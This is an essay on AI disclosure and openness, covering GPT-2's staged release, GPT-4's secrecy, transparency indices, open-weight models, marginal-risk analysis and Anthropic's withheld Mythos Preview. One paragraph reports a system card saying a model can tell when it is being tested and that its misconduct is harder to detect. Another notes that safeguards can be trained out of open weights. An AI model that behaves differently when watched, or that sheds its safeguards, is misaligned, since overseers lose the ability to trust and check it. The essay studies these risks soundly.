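Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had studied for master's degrees at Brown University, published a replica of the full GPT-2 model on 22 August, two days after OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter version. They used about $50,000 worth of computing, which Google supplied as free credits, and reported results similar to OpenAI's on most standard tests. They wanted to show that a malicious group could easily do the same, and that withholding the weights was therefore futile.

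Gokaslan and Cohen's demonstration that the barrier to replication was low was only partly convincing. A government or a company could easily have found $50,000 and two capable engineers, but most spammers and lone propagandists would not have bothered. Once Gokaslan and Cohen put the replica online, those people no longer needed the money or the engineers.

OpenAI therefore kept its secret from a determined outsider for about six months, compared with more than three years for the British discovery of RSA. It withheld its own full model for about ten more weeks. When it released the model on 5 November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no actual cases. It also conceded that it could not know of every threat and that motivated groups could build such models themselves.

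### Publicity stunt or rehearsal?

Many AI researchers thought from the start that the danger was exaggerated. Journalists had tried GPT-2 before the announcement, and headlines described it as too dangerous to release. Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at the chip company Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading hype and fear while making its work harder to reproduce. Critics suspected OpenAI of using its warnings to advertise an incremental advance. That suspicion grew when OpenAI set up a profit-making arm in March 2019 and accepted a $1 billion investment from Microsoft in July.

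OpenAI defended the staged release of GPT-2 as practice, calling it an experiment in responsible disclosure, a term from computer security. By November other groups had released larger language models, so holding GPT-2 back any longer protected nobody. OpenAI said it completed the planned stages anyway to give developers of future powerful models a test case. On this view, the staged release could be useful practice even though GPT-2 was harmless.

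It is reasonable to defend the staged release of GPT-2 as practice for later models, but it had drawbacks. It delayed research on the full model and may have made later warnings less believable. OpenAI also did not use the procedure for its next model, GPT-3, whose weights it never released. The more modest lasting results were a precedent for publishing risk studies alongside a model and a public argument about when to withhold one.

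Supporters of restraint could point to a dispute over research on the H5N1 bird flu virus. In 2011 a Dutch team and an American team submitted papers on the virus to the journals *Science* and *Nature*. That December an American advisory board on biosecurity recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out details that could help someone misuse the work. The researchers and editors were willing to consider this if officials could find a way to give the full papers to scientists and health agencies that needed them, but nobody managed to set up such a system. A meeting at the World Health Organization in February 2012 favoured full publication, and in March the board reversed its advice after reviewing revised manuscripts. It voted unanimously for the American paper and 12 to 6 for the Dutch one, and both appeared within months. The board had no power to compel anyone, and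 its original proposal depended on a way to share the details selectively, which OpenAI later set up on a small scale through agreements with its four partners.

### Does publication help attackers or defenders?

Computer security was another precedent, and most people on both sides of the GPT-2 argument drew on it. Shevlane and Dafoe thought they did so too readily. They proposed a more general way to judge whether a publication would increase or reduce deliberate misuse, by comparing how much it would help attackers and defenders beyond what each could do without it.

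How much attackers gain from published research depends on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or getting it from one another. It also depends on whether they notice the work, whether they understand it, and whether it contains enough of what they need to use it. Some research intended for defence also helps attackers, as when the design of a detector shows them what to avoid.

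The same considerations apply to defenders, who gain little from a warning about a danger they already know. But defenders also need a remedy, so Shevlane and Dafoe ask how many more people would look for one after publication, whether a good one is possible, and how hard it would be to put into use. For example, one change to a website's code can protect all its users, while replacing every lock in a city takes years.

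Shevlane and Dafoe exclude the common argument that withholding a result is pointless because another group will soon publish it, since every laboratory could make the same excuse. They advise researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to adopt. Gokaslan and Cohen's justification for publishing their replica fails this test, but Shevlane and Dafoe's framework does cover their separate observation that attackers could build the model themselves.

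A state with its own AI researchers had little to gain from GPT-2's weights. Small-time fraudsters had more to gain, because they could run and adapt a finished model but not train one. It is unclear how much more, since the model's text often wandered off the subject and cheap human writers were already available. Among defenders, large social media companies had enough AI experts that they could have built a similar model, so academics who studied detection needed the weights more. But the best detectors still fell well short of what a platform needed.

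The February announcement had already alerted defenders to the problem without giving anyone the full model. For a dangerous system, the framework would therefore favour roughly what OpenAI did in the first six months, which was to publish the warning, the paper and a weak version, and share the strong version with researchers who agreed to conditions. After the replica appeared, withholding the original no longer hindered attackers. GPT-2 turned out to do little harm, so the effect on security was probably small in either direction, and the main consideration became the ordinary benefits of open research. Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately leave those benefits out of their framework, so it is not enough on its own to decide whether to publish.

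Gokaslan complained in an interview with Shevlane and Dafoe that OpenAI waited much longer to publish than people who find software flaws, who often wait only about a month. Those people wait so that someone can repair the flaw. OpenAI's delay gave researchers time to study GPT-2, but nobody was preparing a fix that would make the full model safe by November. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and that this would happen more often in AI than in computer security.

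### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

OpenAI changed what it withheld in two steps. Its 2020 paper on GPT-3 still described the model in detail, including its size (175 billion weights), the computing power used to train it and the mix of training texts. But OpenAI kept the weights private and sold access to the model over the internet. It said that sales would pay for research, that few companies could run so large a model themselves, and that it could cut off customers who misused it. A competitor with enough money could still use the paper to build a similar model.

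OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes GPT-4 as a Transformer, the standard design for language models, trained on public and licensed data and then adjusted with human feedback. It gives no further details of the architecture, size, hardware, computing power, data or training method. OpenAI attributed the omissions to "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of models like GPT-4.

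The report gives much more detail on performance. GPT-4 scored in the top 10 percent of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, scored in the bottom 10 percent. OpenAI also published a system card, a developer's report on a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards, which covered risks such as disinformation, privacy and cybersecurity. It also released the software it used to test its models.

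One scientific result in the report shows how finely a developer can separate a finding from the means to repeat it. OpenAI wanted to forecast GPT-4's skill before training it, using the formula

L(C) = aC^b + c

Here L is the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, C is the computing power spent on training, and c is the loss that no amount of computing power removes. OpenAI found the constants a, b and c by fitting the formula to models that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, and the formula accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss. The published chart sets GPT-4's computing power at 1 and expresses everything else as a fraction of it. It showed readers that the forecast worked, and rivals that large training runs were a predictable investment, but it did not show how much computing power GPT-4 had used.

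Sutskever was more direct about the reasons in an interview with The Verge that month. He said that GPT-4 had taken nearly all of OpenAI a long time to develop, and that many companies wanted to do the same. Safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", but he expected this to change as models became capable of greater harm. Asked about OpenAI's earlier openness, he said the company had been wrong and predicted that within a few years everyone would see that open-sourcing AI was unwise.

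Other companies caught up with GPT-4 without the details OpenAI had withheld. Google announced a comparable model, Gemini Ultra, in December 2023, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus outscored GPT-4 on many tests in March 2024. The secrecy may have slowed them, but it did not keep GPT-4's level of capability scarce for much more than a year.

### Separating safety from competition

A developer that cites both safety and competition as reasons for withholding its methods is hard to contradict. If a critic objects that a criminal has no use for the number of chips in a data centre, the company can answer that its rivals do. If the critic objects that a non-profit founded to benefit everyone should not hide research for money, the company can answer that the research is dangerous. Either reason would lead the company to withhold its methods, so the decision to withhold them is not evidence of which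 one motivated it. The company also does not have to estimate how much harm a disclosure would cause, because the commercial reason would be enough by itself.

The two motives can still be told apart where they would lead to different conduct. The simplest check is to ask who could do harm with each withheld item. A list of the websites and books in GPT-4's training data would have helped rivals and copyright owners, several of whom sued OpenAI later in 2023, but it is hard to see how it would have helped a terrorist. The training method is a harder case because it could help both a competitor and a hostile state.

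A company's choice of whom to show its methods to is also evidence of its motive, since a company worried only about misuse can show them to auditors or regulators who keep them confidential. In the GPT-4 report, OpenAI said it planned to give further details to third parties who could advise on weighing secrecy against scientific value, but it named none of them and set no date. OpenAI lost no sales by withholding GPT-4's methods, because customers could use the model without them. A developer that keeps a finished product off the market gives up revenue, so Anthropic's decision in April 2026 not to put Claude Mythos Preview on general sale is better evidence of concern about misuse.

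By these standards, competition explains most of what OpenAI withheld in 2023, which matches Sutskever's own ranking. Safety better explains why OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2. OpenAI had no product to protect in February 2019, gave the full model to outside researchers for non-commercial study, and released it after finding little sign of harm. OpenAI no doubt welcomed the publicity, but publicity alone gave it little reason to pay for nine months of follow-up.

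The distinction between commercial and safety secrets disappears if a company believes that its lead over rivals improves safety by giving it time to test, because every secret that protects the lead then serves safety too. Outsiders can also check this claim, but only if the company reports how long a finished model waited before release, what the tests found and what changed as a result. The lead does not improve safety if the company uses it to release the next model sooner.

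### What developers disclose now

Since 2023, researchers from Stanford, Princeton and other universities have graded AI companies in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. A foundation model is a large, general model that others build products on. A company gets one point for each of 100 kinds of information it makes public, from the source of its training data to its policy on whistleblowers. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) reports that the average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while Elon Musk's xAI and the image generator Midjourney each scored 14.

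OpenAI's transparency score fell by 14 points between 2024 and 2025, and Meta's fell by 29, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Of the six companies graded in all three editions, these two ranked highest in 2023 and lowest in 2025. OpenAI, Google, Amazon and three other companies received no points in 2025 for basic information about their models, such as size and architecture. The index graded OpenAI on o3 and Google on Gemini 2.5, both of which newer models have since replaced.

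The average score fell partly because the researchers rewrote the questions in 2025 and raised the standard for several answers, so the averages are not strictly comparable across years. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74 percent in 2024 to 30 percent in 2025. Some companies did withdraw information. AI21 Labs disclosed its computing power, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. The index gives every item equal weight, so a company earns as much for disclosing its water consumption as for disclosing its tests for dangerous capabilities. A high score therefore measures how many items a company discloses, not how safe its models are.

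Companies that release their weights scored higher on average than those that don't, but they often didn't explain how they had made the models. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba scored 32 and 26. Wan and colleagues found that companies were most secretive about training data, computing power, and the use and effects of their models. Companies disclosed more about tests, though often not enough for outsiders to repeat them. None adequately reported how far its training data overlapped with the test questions, so a high score may reflect questions the model had already seen.

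System cards have changed most in how they cover a model's behaviour. In 2023 OpenAI mainly described what people might do with GPT-4. In its 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra, it also discusses what the model might do against its developer's wishes. OpenAI acknowledges that its alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as intended, are less informative when the model can tell that it is being tested. It also discloses that misconduct is harder to detect by watching Astra work than by watching its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, OpenAI found that Astra set off about half as many warnings of serious misbehaviour as Sol. These two disclosures are more useful together, because fewer warnings are less reassuring when misconduct is harder to detect.

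The GPT-4 report described a single model for everyone. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), dated 1 September, covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, and explains how they offer the same underlying model to different users with different protections. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity.

Descriptions of training data have hardly changed since 2023, when OpenAI said it had trained GPT-4 on publicly available data and data licensed from other companies. In its June 2026 card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic describes a "proprietary mix" of public internet text, public and private datasets, and synthetic (computer-generated) data. Anthropic's description adds synthetic data as a category, but neither company specifies what any of the categories contain.

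Google gives slightly more technical detail. Its 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 names the architecture, a "sparse mixture-of-experts", in which each piece of text passes through only part of the network. The *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* describes in general terms how the data was filtered, and adds that Google trained the model on its own chips. OpenAI had withheld even the type of hardware in 2023, but the type of chip reveals little about the scale of the training without the number used. In its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), Google DeepMind promised more essential information than in earlier cards, including about the training data.

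Some information now goes to governments or other companies but never reaches the public. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that worked with OpenAI on publication norms in 2019, reviewed 13 organisations for its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* and found that this private sharing is increasing. The public now knows more about how people use AI and how it may affect jobs, but still doesn't know how common serious incidents and most kinds of misuse are. OpenAI had the same problem in 2019, when it looked for misuse of GPT-2 and could report only what it happened to find.

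Models that companies use internally before release, or never release, are even harder to judge. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes a list of facts that developers could publish about these models, especially when the models help with AI research. The paper acknowledges that disclosure could intensify the race between companies, but considers this risk minimal compared with the benefit of outside oversight. It also warns that companies might disclose nothing beyond the list, which is meant as a minimum.

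## Open-weight models: the case for release and its limits

After GPT-2, OpenAI did not release the weights of another language model until August 2025. Meanwhile, Meta and several Chinese companies released the weights of models that were only a few months behind the best commercial ones. Anyone can download such a model, run it in private, change it and pass it on, and the developer cannot monitor or stop them. That freedom benefits researchers, hospitals and small companies, but also criminals and hostile states.

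### Open weights and open source

Companies often call their open-weight models "open source". Open-source software comes with source code, the text that programmers write and edit, and a licence that lets anyone use, study, change and share it. Weights are a poor substitute for source code. They are billions of numbers that no person wrote, and someone with only the weights can adjust a model but cannot find out what data it was trained on or retrain it from scratch.

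The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, published in October 2024, keeps the four freedoms. It also requires developers to release the weights, the complete code for preparing the data and for training and running the model, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

The disputed part is the training data. Under the definition, a developer must share whatever data the law allows, explain where to get data that is public or for sale, and describe the rest. A hospital could then use the description of another hospital's private records to assemble a similar dataset from its own patients. Critics want developers to release all the training data, because otherwise nobody can fully reproduce or check a system. The Open Source Initiative answers that such a rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche. Mozilla's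 *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) illustrates the difficulty with a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for the Māori language under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them.

Volunteers tried the definition out on existing models. OLMo, from the non-profit research institute Ai2, passed, and Meta's Llama 2 failed.

| | OLMo | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
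| Weights | public, including versions saved during training | public, final versions only |
| Training code | public | withheld |
| Training data | public | withheld, apart from a general description |
| Licence | any use | very large companies need Meta's permission; nobody may use the output to improve rival language models |

Few developers release as much as Ai2. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none included the information about data that the definition requires.

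### Llama, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss

Meta released the first Llama model in February 2023 to researchers who applied for access. Within about a week someone posted the weights online, which ended Meta's control over who could have them. Meta made Llama 2 available to almost everyone that July, and in July 2024 it released Llama 3.1, whose largest version had 405 billion weights. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said that Meta did not make its money selling access to models, so giving them away cost it little, and that it did not want to depend on a competitor's closed technology. Jack Morton had reasoned similarly about the transistor at Bell Labs.

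The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025 under a licence that allowed almost any use. R1 was a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI had introduced such models four months earlier without explaining how it trained them. DeepSeek published the weights and a paper describing its method, but withheld the training data and code.

The method was reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. The model answered each mathematics or programming question several times, and software checked the answers. DeepSeek then scored each answer against the others in its group:

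score = (reward − average reward in the group) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

If one answer in four is right and gets a reward of 1 while the others get 0, comparing rewards within the group gives the right answer a score of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the model more likely to produce answers like the one that scored well. Earlier methods needed a second large model to estimate how good an answer was, but the group comparison made that unnecessary. During this training, an experimental version of R1 improved from 15.6 to 71 percent on an American school mathematics competition.

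In September 2025 the journal *Nature* published a longer version of the paper. At the request of peer reviewers, DeepSeek had added some detail about the training data and safety. It also disclosed that the reinforcement learning had cost about $294,000, on top of roughly $6 million for the base model. OpenAI had published no comparable account of its reasoning models.

OpenAI returned to open weights on 5 August 2025 with two reasoning models called gpt-oss, the larger of which had about 117 billion weights. It had postponed the release to run more safety tests because it could not withdraw the weights afterwards. In one test, OpenAI staff simulated misuse by training the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The resulting model was still weaker than o3, which OpenAI already sold, and was at most slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models.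 OpenAI described the architecture of gpt-oss but, as with GPT-4, withheld the training data.

### What companies release in late 2026

Meta has become more selective about which models it releases openly. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source. Meta announced a new model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, and in August it released the weights of the much smaller Muse Glimmer under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence (Davison, *Meta launches open AI model*, 2026). Muse Spark Open, with 816 billion weights, followed on 15 October (Meta, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026). Amazon overtook it on 1 December with a model called Ergo. OpenAI does not release the weights of its leading GPT-6 models.

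Chinese companies publish the strongest open-weight models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi series and Z.ai's GLM series. Moonshot put Kimi K3.1 Pro on sale in October 2026 and released the weights on 4 November, so even with an open-weight model, the developer was the only one able to run it for the first few weeks.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap between open-weight and closed models on a common scale of benchmark scores. For each open-weight model, he counted back from the day its weights came out to the first day a closed model on public sale had scored at least as well.

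| Model | Weights released | Days behind on release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 175 |

The gap grows after each release until the next one. By 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. Other methods give slightly longer gaps. Mozilla estimated about 4.4 months from the length of the tasks that models can complete. All these figures compare public models, but a company may have had an unreleased model at the same level much earlier.

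The gap has been wider in hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that figure for GLM-5.3 on an index from the research group Epoch AI. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) put the gap at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models were about equally good at attacking three new simulated networks. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, five months before Moonshot released Kimi's weights.

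### The arguments for release

With the weights, outsiders can examine a model's internals as well as question it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) explains that several kinds of safety and security research need this access, and that some studies need a model without the filters that companies add. Researchers can also repeat an experiment years later on the same model, whereas companies regularly retire closed ones. But to trace a bias to its source or check whether a model had already seen the test questions, researchers also need the training data, which most open-weight developers withhold. Nor can they learn from the weights how people use a model. Even the developer may not know, because it normally receives no record of what people do with their copies.

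Users who hold the weights don't depend on a single supplier. The US government's June 2026 order cut Anthropic's customers off from Fable 5, but it could not have switched off a downloaded model. A bank or hospital can also run the model on its own computers without sending confidential records to anyone. These benefits require only the weights, the software to run them and a suitable licence, so most of today's open-weight models offer them even though their training remains secret.

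Running an open-weight model requires hardware. At four bits per weight, Muse Glimmer's 30 billion weights take up about 15 gigabytes, which fits on a single good graphics card, but Muse Spark Open needs more than 400 gigabytes. In a survey of about 1,400 developers for Mozilla, 79 percent used open models and 71 percent used closed ones, with half using both. Yet open models reached finished products 12 percentage points less often, and the most common complaint was the cost of computing. Many users therefore rent an open-weight model from a hosting company. They still rely on a supplier but can switch to another that runs the same model.

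Weights are enough for someone who only wants to adapt a model to a neglected language, but a laboratory that wants to train a better model learns more from a paper such as DeepSeek's, which any competitor could read and apply to its own model. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, a 2017 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, lists several reasons why companies might invest in research even if rivals can copy the results. Copying takes time, a company may own something that gains value from the invention, and talented researchers prefer employers that let them publish. Zuckerberg's explanation for Llama fits the second reason, and OpenAI's early openness fits the third.

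The political argument is that a few companies should not decide alone how AI systems may behave. Kapoor and colleagues point out that the developer of a closed model makes this choice for everyone, while anyone with a model's weights can choose differently. Companies that build products on open-weight models also face lower barriers to entry. Training Llama 2 took 3.3 million hours of chip time, which would have cost about $6 million at early 2024 rental prices, and Meta's release spared others that expense.

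Some evidence suggests that use has shifted. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, eight of the ten models that processed the most text in August 2026 were open-weight, according to Mozilla, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. These figures exclude customers who buy directly from a developer, so they probably understate the use of closed models. They also suggest that release has spread influence from a few American companies to only a few Chinese ones. Publishing weights doesn't give newcomers the chips to train a rival, and Kapoor and colleagues doubt that it will reduce concentration among chip makers and cloud companies. A public body could train its own model, as a Swiss consortium has done, but it would need computing power as well as published methods.

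### The objections

A developer cannot recall weights that others have downloaded, and a licence is hard to enforce once copies spread, as they did with the first Llama. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted an early Llama model for intelligence work, although Meta's licence forbade military use.

Safeguards on open-weight models are also easy to remove. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but a user who has the weights can train the refusals away and delete any separate filter that comes with the model. Safeguards on closed models fail too, so Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed release is safe. But the owner of a closed model can fix its safeguards after they fail.

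Releasing weights also helps rivals, who can build on them without paying for the failed experiments that preceded them. Sutskever defended keeping GPT-4's methods secret on these grounds, and the same argument applies between countries. But DeepSeek's paper gave American laboratories an account of a Chinese rival's reasoning method, so restricting publication would cut off an exchange of research that now runs in both directions.

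### The marginal-risk test

Most of these objections would also apply to a harmless model. Deciding whether a release is dangerous requires estimating its marginal risk, which is the harm it makes possible beyond what existing tools and knowledge allow. Kapoor and colleagues proposed six steps for estimating it and, in early 2024, applied them to automated searches for software flaws.

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. Here, individual hackers, small groups or states use a model to find flaws they can exploit.
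2. Establish the risk without open models. Attackers already had good automated tools, such as programs that bombard software with random input until it fails.
3. Examine existing defences. Software makers could run the same tools first, and many paid outsiders to report flaws.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no malicious user who had succeeded in finding flaws this way.
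5. Ask how easily defenders could respond. They could use models too, and they had better access to their own systems.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The analysis assumed that defenders would keep their advantage in tools, and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low. For fake sexual images of real people, the same steps led them to the opposite conclusion. Open models could learn to depict a particular person, ran on an ordinary laptop or phone, and had already caused documented harm, and there was no good defence in sight. They also found that six of seven earlier studies of misuse had skipped or only partly completed some of the steps. The marginal risk had therefore not yet been measured, and those studies did not show that open models were safe.

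The answer for software has changed since 2024, mainly at the fourth step. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each, by studying repairs that its makers had written but users had not yet received. A repair shows where the flaw was, so anyone who can read it quickly has a short time to attack. Skilled people could already do this, but an open-weight model makes it cheap and repeatable. The fifth step looks worse too, because software makers now have to deliver repairs faster than a model can decipher them.

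This was a controlled test. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) notes in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that a criminal with a working browser attack would still have to get victims to visit a malicious website. Earlier in October 2026, he had argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if the weights of Claude Mythos Preview had leaked in April. He wrote that GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level and that there was little public sign of disaster more than a month after its release. After a wave of serious security flaws came to light, Lambert largely kept to his view, but said he was nervous about it and that "fine" might be the wrong word.

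His comparison probably understates the danger of a leak in April. GLM-5.3 came out months after Mythos Preview, so defenders had already had time to use such models to find and fix flaws. The gap between closed and open models is useful because it gives defenders this time, and AISI treats it as advance notice of what will soon be available without protection. A gap of four to seven months helps only those who can fix their systems that quickly.

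The result also depends on the baseline. In an invented example, criminals carry out 100 serious attacks a year with existing tools, 110 once a closed model with safeguards is on sale, and 140 if its weights are public. The marginal risk of releasing the weights is 40 attacks a year compared with having no model, or 30 compared with only selling access. If another company has already released an equally capable model, the marginal risk may be close to zero. Each developer can then truthfully say that its own release adds little, even as the total risk keeps rising. OpenAI's comparison of each GPT-2 version with the previous one hid the full increase in a similar way. For gpt-oss, OpenAI used both its own closed model and other companies' open models as baselines, which is more informative than using either alone.

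Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot settle whether to release a model. It doesn't weigh the benefits against the risk, and it covers only dangers that someone has thought of.

### Bostrom's argument about the race

The marginal-risk test is about what people do with a finished model, whereas Bostrom was concerned with how openness affects the companies building the next one. He used "openness" to mean publishing code and ideas promptly, which goes further than releasing weights.

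If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ only in computing power and data, so more of them will be close to the leader. Suppose the leader has built a very advanced system and needs six more months to make it controllable. It can wait and stay ahead if its lead is a year, but not if its lead is two months, unless its rivals wait too. The same applies to a safety measure that makes the system slower. Having more rivals also makes it more likely that one of them will press on without safeguards. If each has an independent 10 percent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 19 percent with two rivals and 65 percent with ten.

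Bostrom expected openness to be mostly beneficial in the short term, and thought it would make it less likely that one group could monopolise advanced AI. He did not conclude that secrecy is better, and he favoured openness about safety methods and a developer's goals, which helps outsiders contribute and monitor the developer without necessarily helping competitors catch up. But he doubted that many AI systems would keep one another in check, since systems built from shared code might share the same flaw.

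The competition he feared has arrived, though open weights are only part of the cause. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that models from Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place on Epoch AI's general index of capability, with Google close behind. All three companies keep their weights and most of their methods secret, and their models were closer to one another than to any open-weight model. If one of the three paused for six months, its closed rivals would overtake it first. Open-weight models would make a joint pause harder to agree on, because the developer of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was only about three months behind, would have to agree as well.

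### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 two Chinese ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's list of export controls, 23 of them in AI. The state-run Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that 14 would be banned from export and 26 restricted. The bans would cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence, core government work or critical information systems. The ministries invited comments until 15 November. According to China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology Amid US Trade Truce* (2026), a consultant said exporters would have to register immediately, even for exports already under way.

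China's draft export controls treat open-source releases more leniently than other exports. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports an exemption for technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and simplified licensing for further open-source exports. The rules would apply when a company deploys a restricted model overseas, but not when foreign customers use one online through an API. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim of the rules was to prevent misuse. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) describes the revision as routine and not directed at any country.

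Existing open-weight models would therefore stay available. A company with a new model that contains restricted technology would apparently need a licence to publish the weights, but not to sell foreigners access to the model, which would give it a reason to withhold the weights. The effect would depend largely on how readily officials grant the simplified licences. If the leading Chinese companies stopped releasing weights, the closest substitute would be Amazon's Ergo. On 3 December, Raschka put Ergo 177 days behind the best closed models, almost twice as far behind as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

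## Claude Mythos Preview: a published report on a withheld model

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic published a long report on Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that almost nobody could use. Anthropic kept it off general sale because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Selected organisations could use it to look for flaws in important software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Nine weeks later Anthropic began selling a model of the same class to everyone, with extra safeguards. By about the end of August anyone could download a Chinese model with a similar score on a test of flaw-finding. In November most of the flaws Anthropic had reported still had no known fix.

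### What Anthropic published and what it kept

The system card runs to 244 pages. It was Anthropic's first for a model the company did not offer commercially, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*.

Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), said that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It described three cases that the software's maintainers had already repaired. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. FFmpeg, which many programs use to play video, had a 16-year-old flaw in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem. Several flaws in Linux, used together, gave an ordinary user complete control of a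 machine. DataNorth's *Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview with focus on cybersecurity* reported that Mythos Preview scored 83.1 percent on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known flaws, compared with 66.6 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next-best model.

For many unrepaired flaws, Anthropic published only a hash, a string of characters computed from the written details. Nobody can feasibly work back from the string to the flaw. Once Anthropic releases the details, anyone can recompute the string and confirm that the company had them when it posted the hash. When Gregory Breit's committee held back fission papers in 1940, it promised physicists that the papers would keep their original dates. A hash gives similar proof of timing without a trusted committee, but it doesn't prove that a flaw is real or serious.

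Project Glasswing had 12 launch partners, counting Anthropic. The others were the technology companies Microsoft, Google, Apple, Nvidia, Cisco, Broadcom and Amazon Web Services, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 further organisations that build or maintain critical software got access to the model. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. After the free period, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $125 per million of output.

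Anthropic has disclosed little about how it builds models of this class. *Behold Mythos!* lists the size, architecture, training data and training methods of the next two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, as undisclosed. OpenAI had withheld the same details about GPT-4. The danger of hacking explains Anthropic's restrictions on the use of Mythos Preview, but not all of these omissions.

### The case for giving defenders the model first

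Anthropic expected that other developers would soon build equally capable models, and that some might not deploy them safely. Withholding Mythos Preview could therefore only delay attackers' access to such a model. Defenders would use the delay to find and repair flaws, leaving fewer to exploit. Meanwhile, Anthropic would develop safeguards to detect and block the most dangerous output. It planned to test them first on a less capable Opus model, and to offer Mythos-class models widely once the safeguards worked.

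The plan extended coordinated disclosure, the practice of reporting a security flaw privately to those who can fix it and publishing the details later. Anthropic restricted both the details of the flaws and the tool that found them. The plan also assumed that repairs would keep pace with discoveries, since finding a flaw protects users only after someone fixes it and they install the fix.

### Has fixing kept pace with finding?

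In May, Anthropic began publishing a running count of flaws in open-source software. Openwall (2026), a computer security project, preserved an early version on its mailing list, and Anthropic (2026) gives the figures for November.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws known to have a fix | 97 | 629 |
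| Share with a fix | 6% | 12% |
| Flaws without a known fix | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers fixed about three, so the backlog tripled even though the share of flaws with a fix doubled.

The reported flaws come from a list of 37,966 candidates. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these by November and judged 94.2 percent of those reviewed to be real. Anthropic says that human review limits its pace, and that many confirmed flaws are still unreported because it lacks the capacity to report them. It sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports directly to maintainers without outside review, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings.

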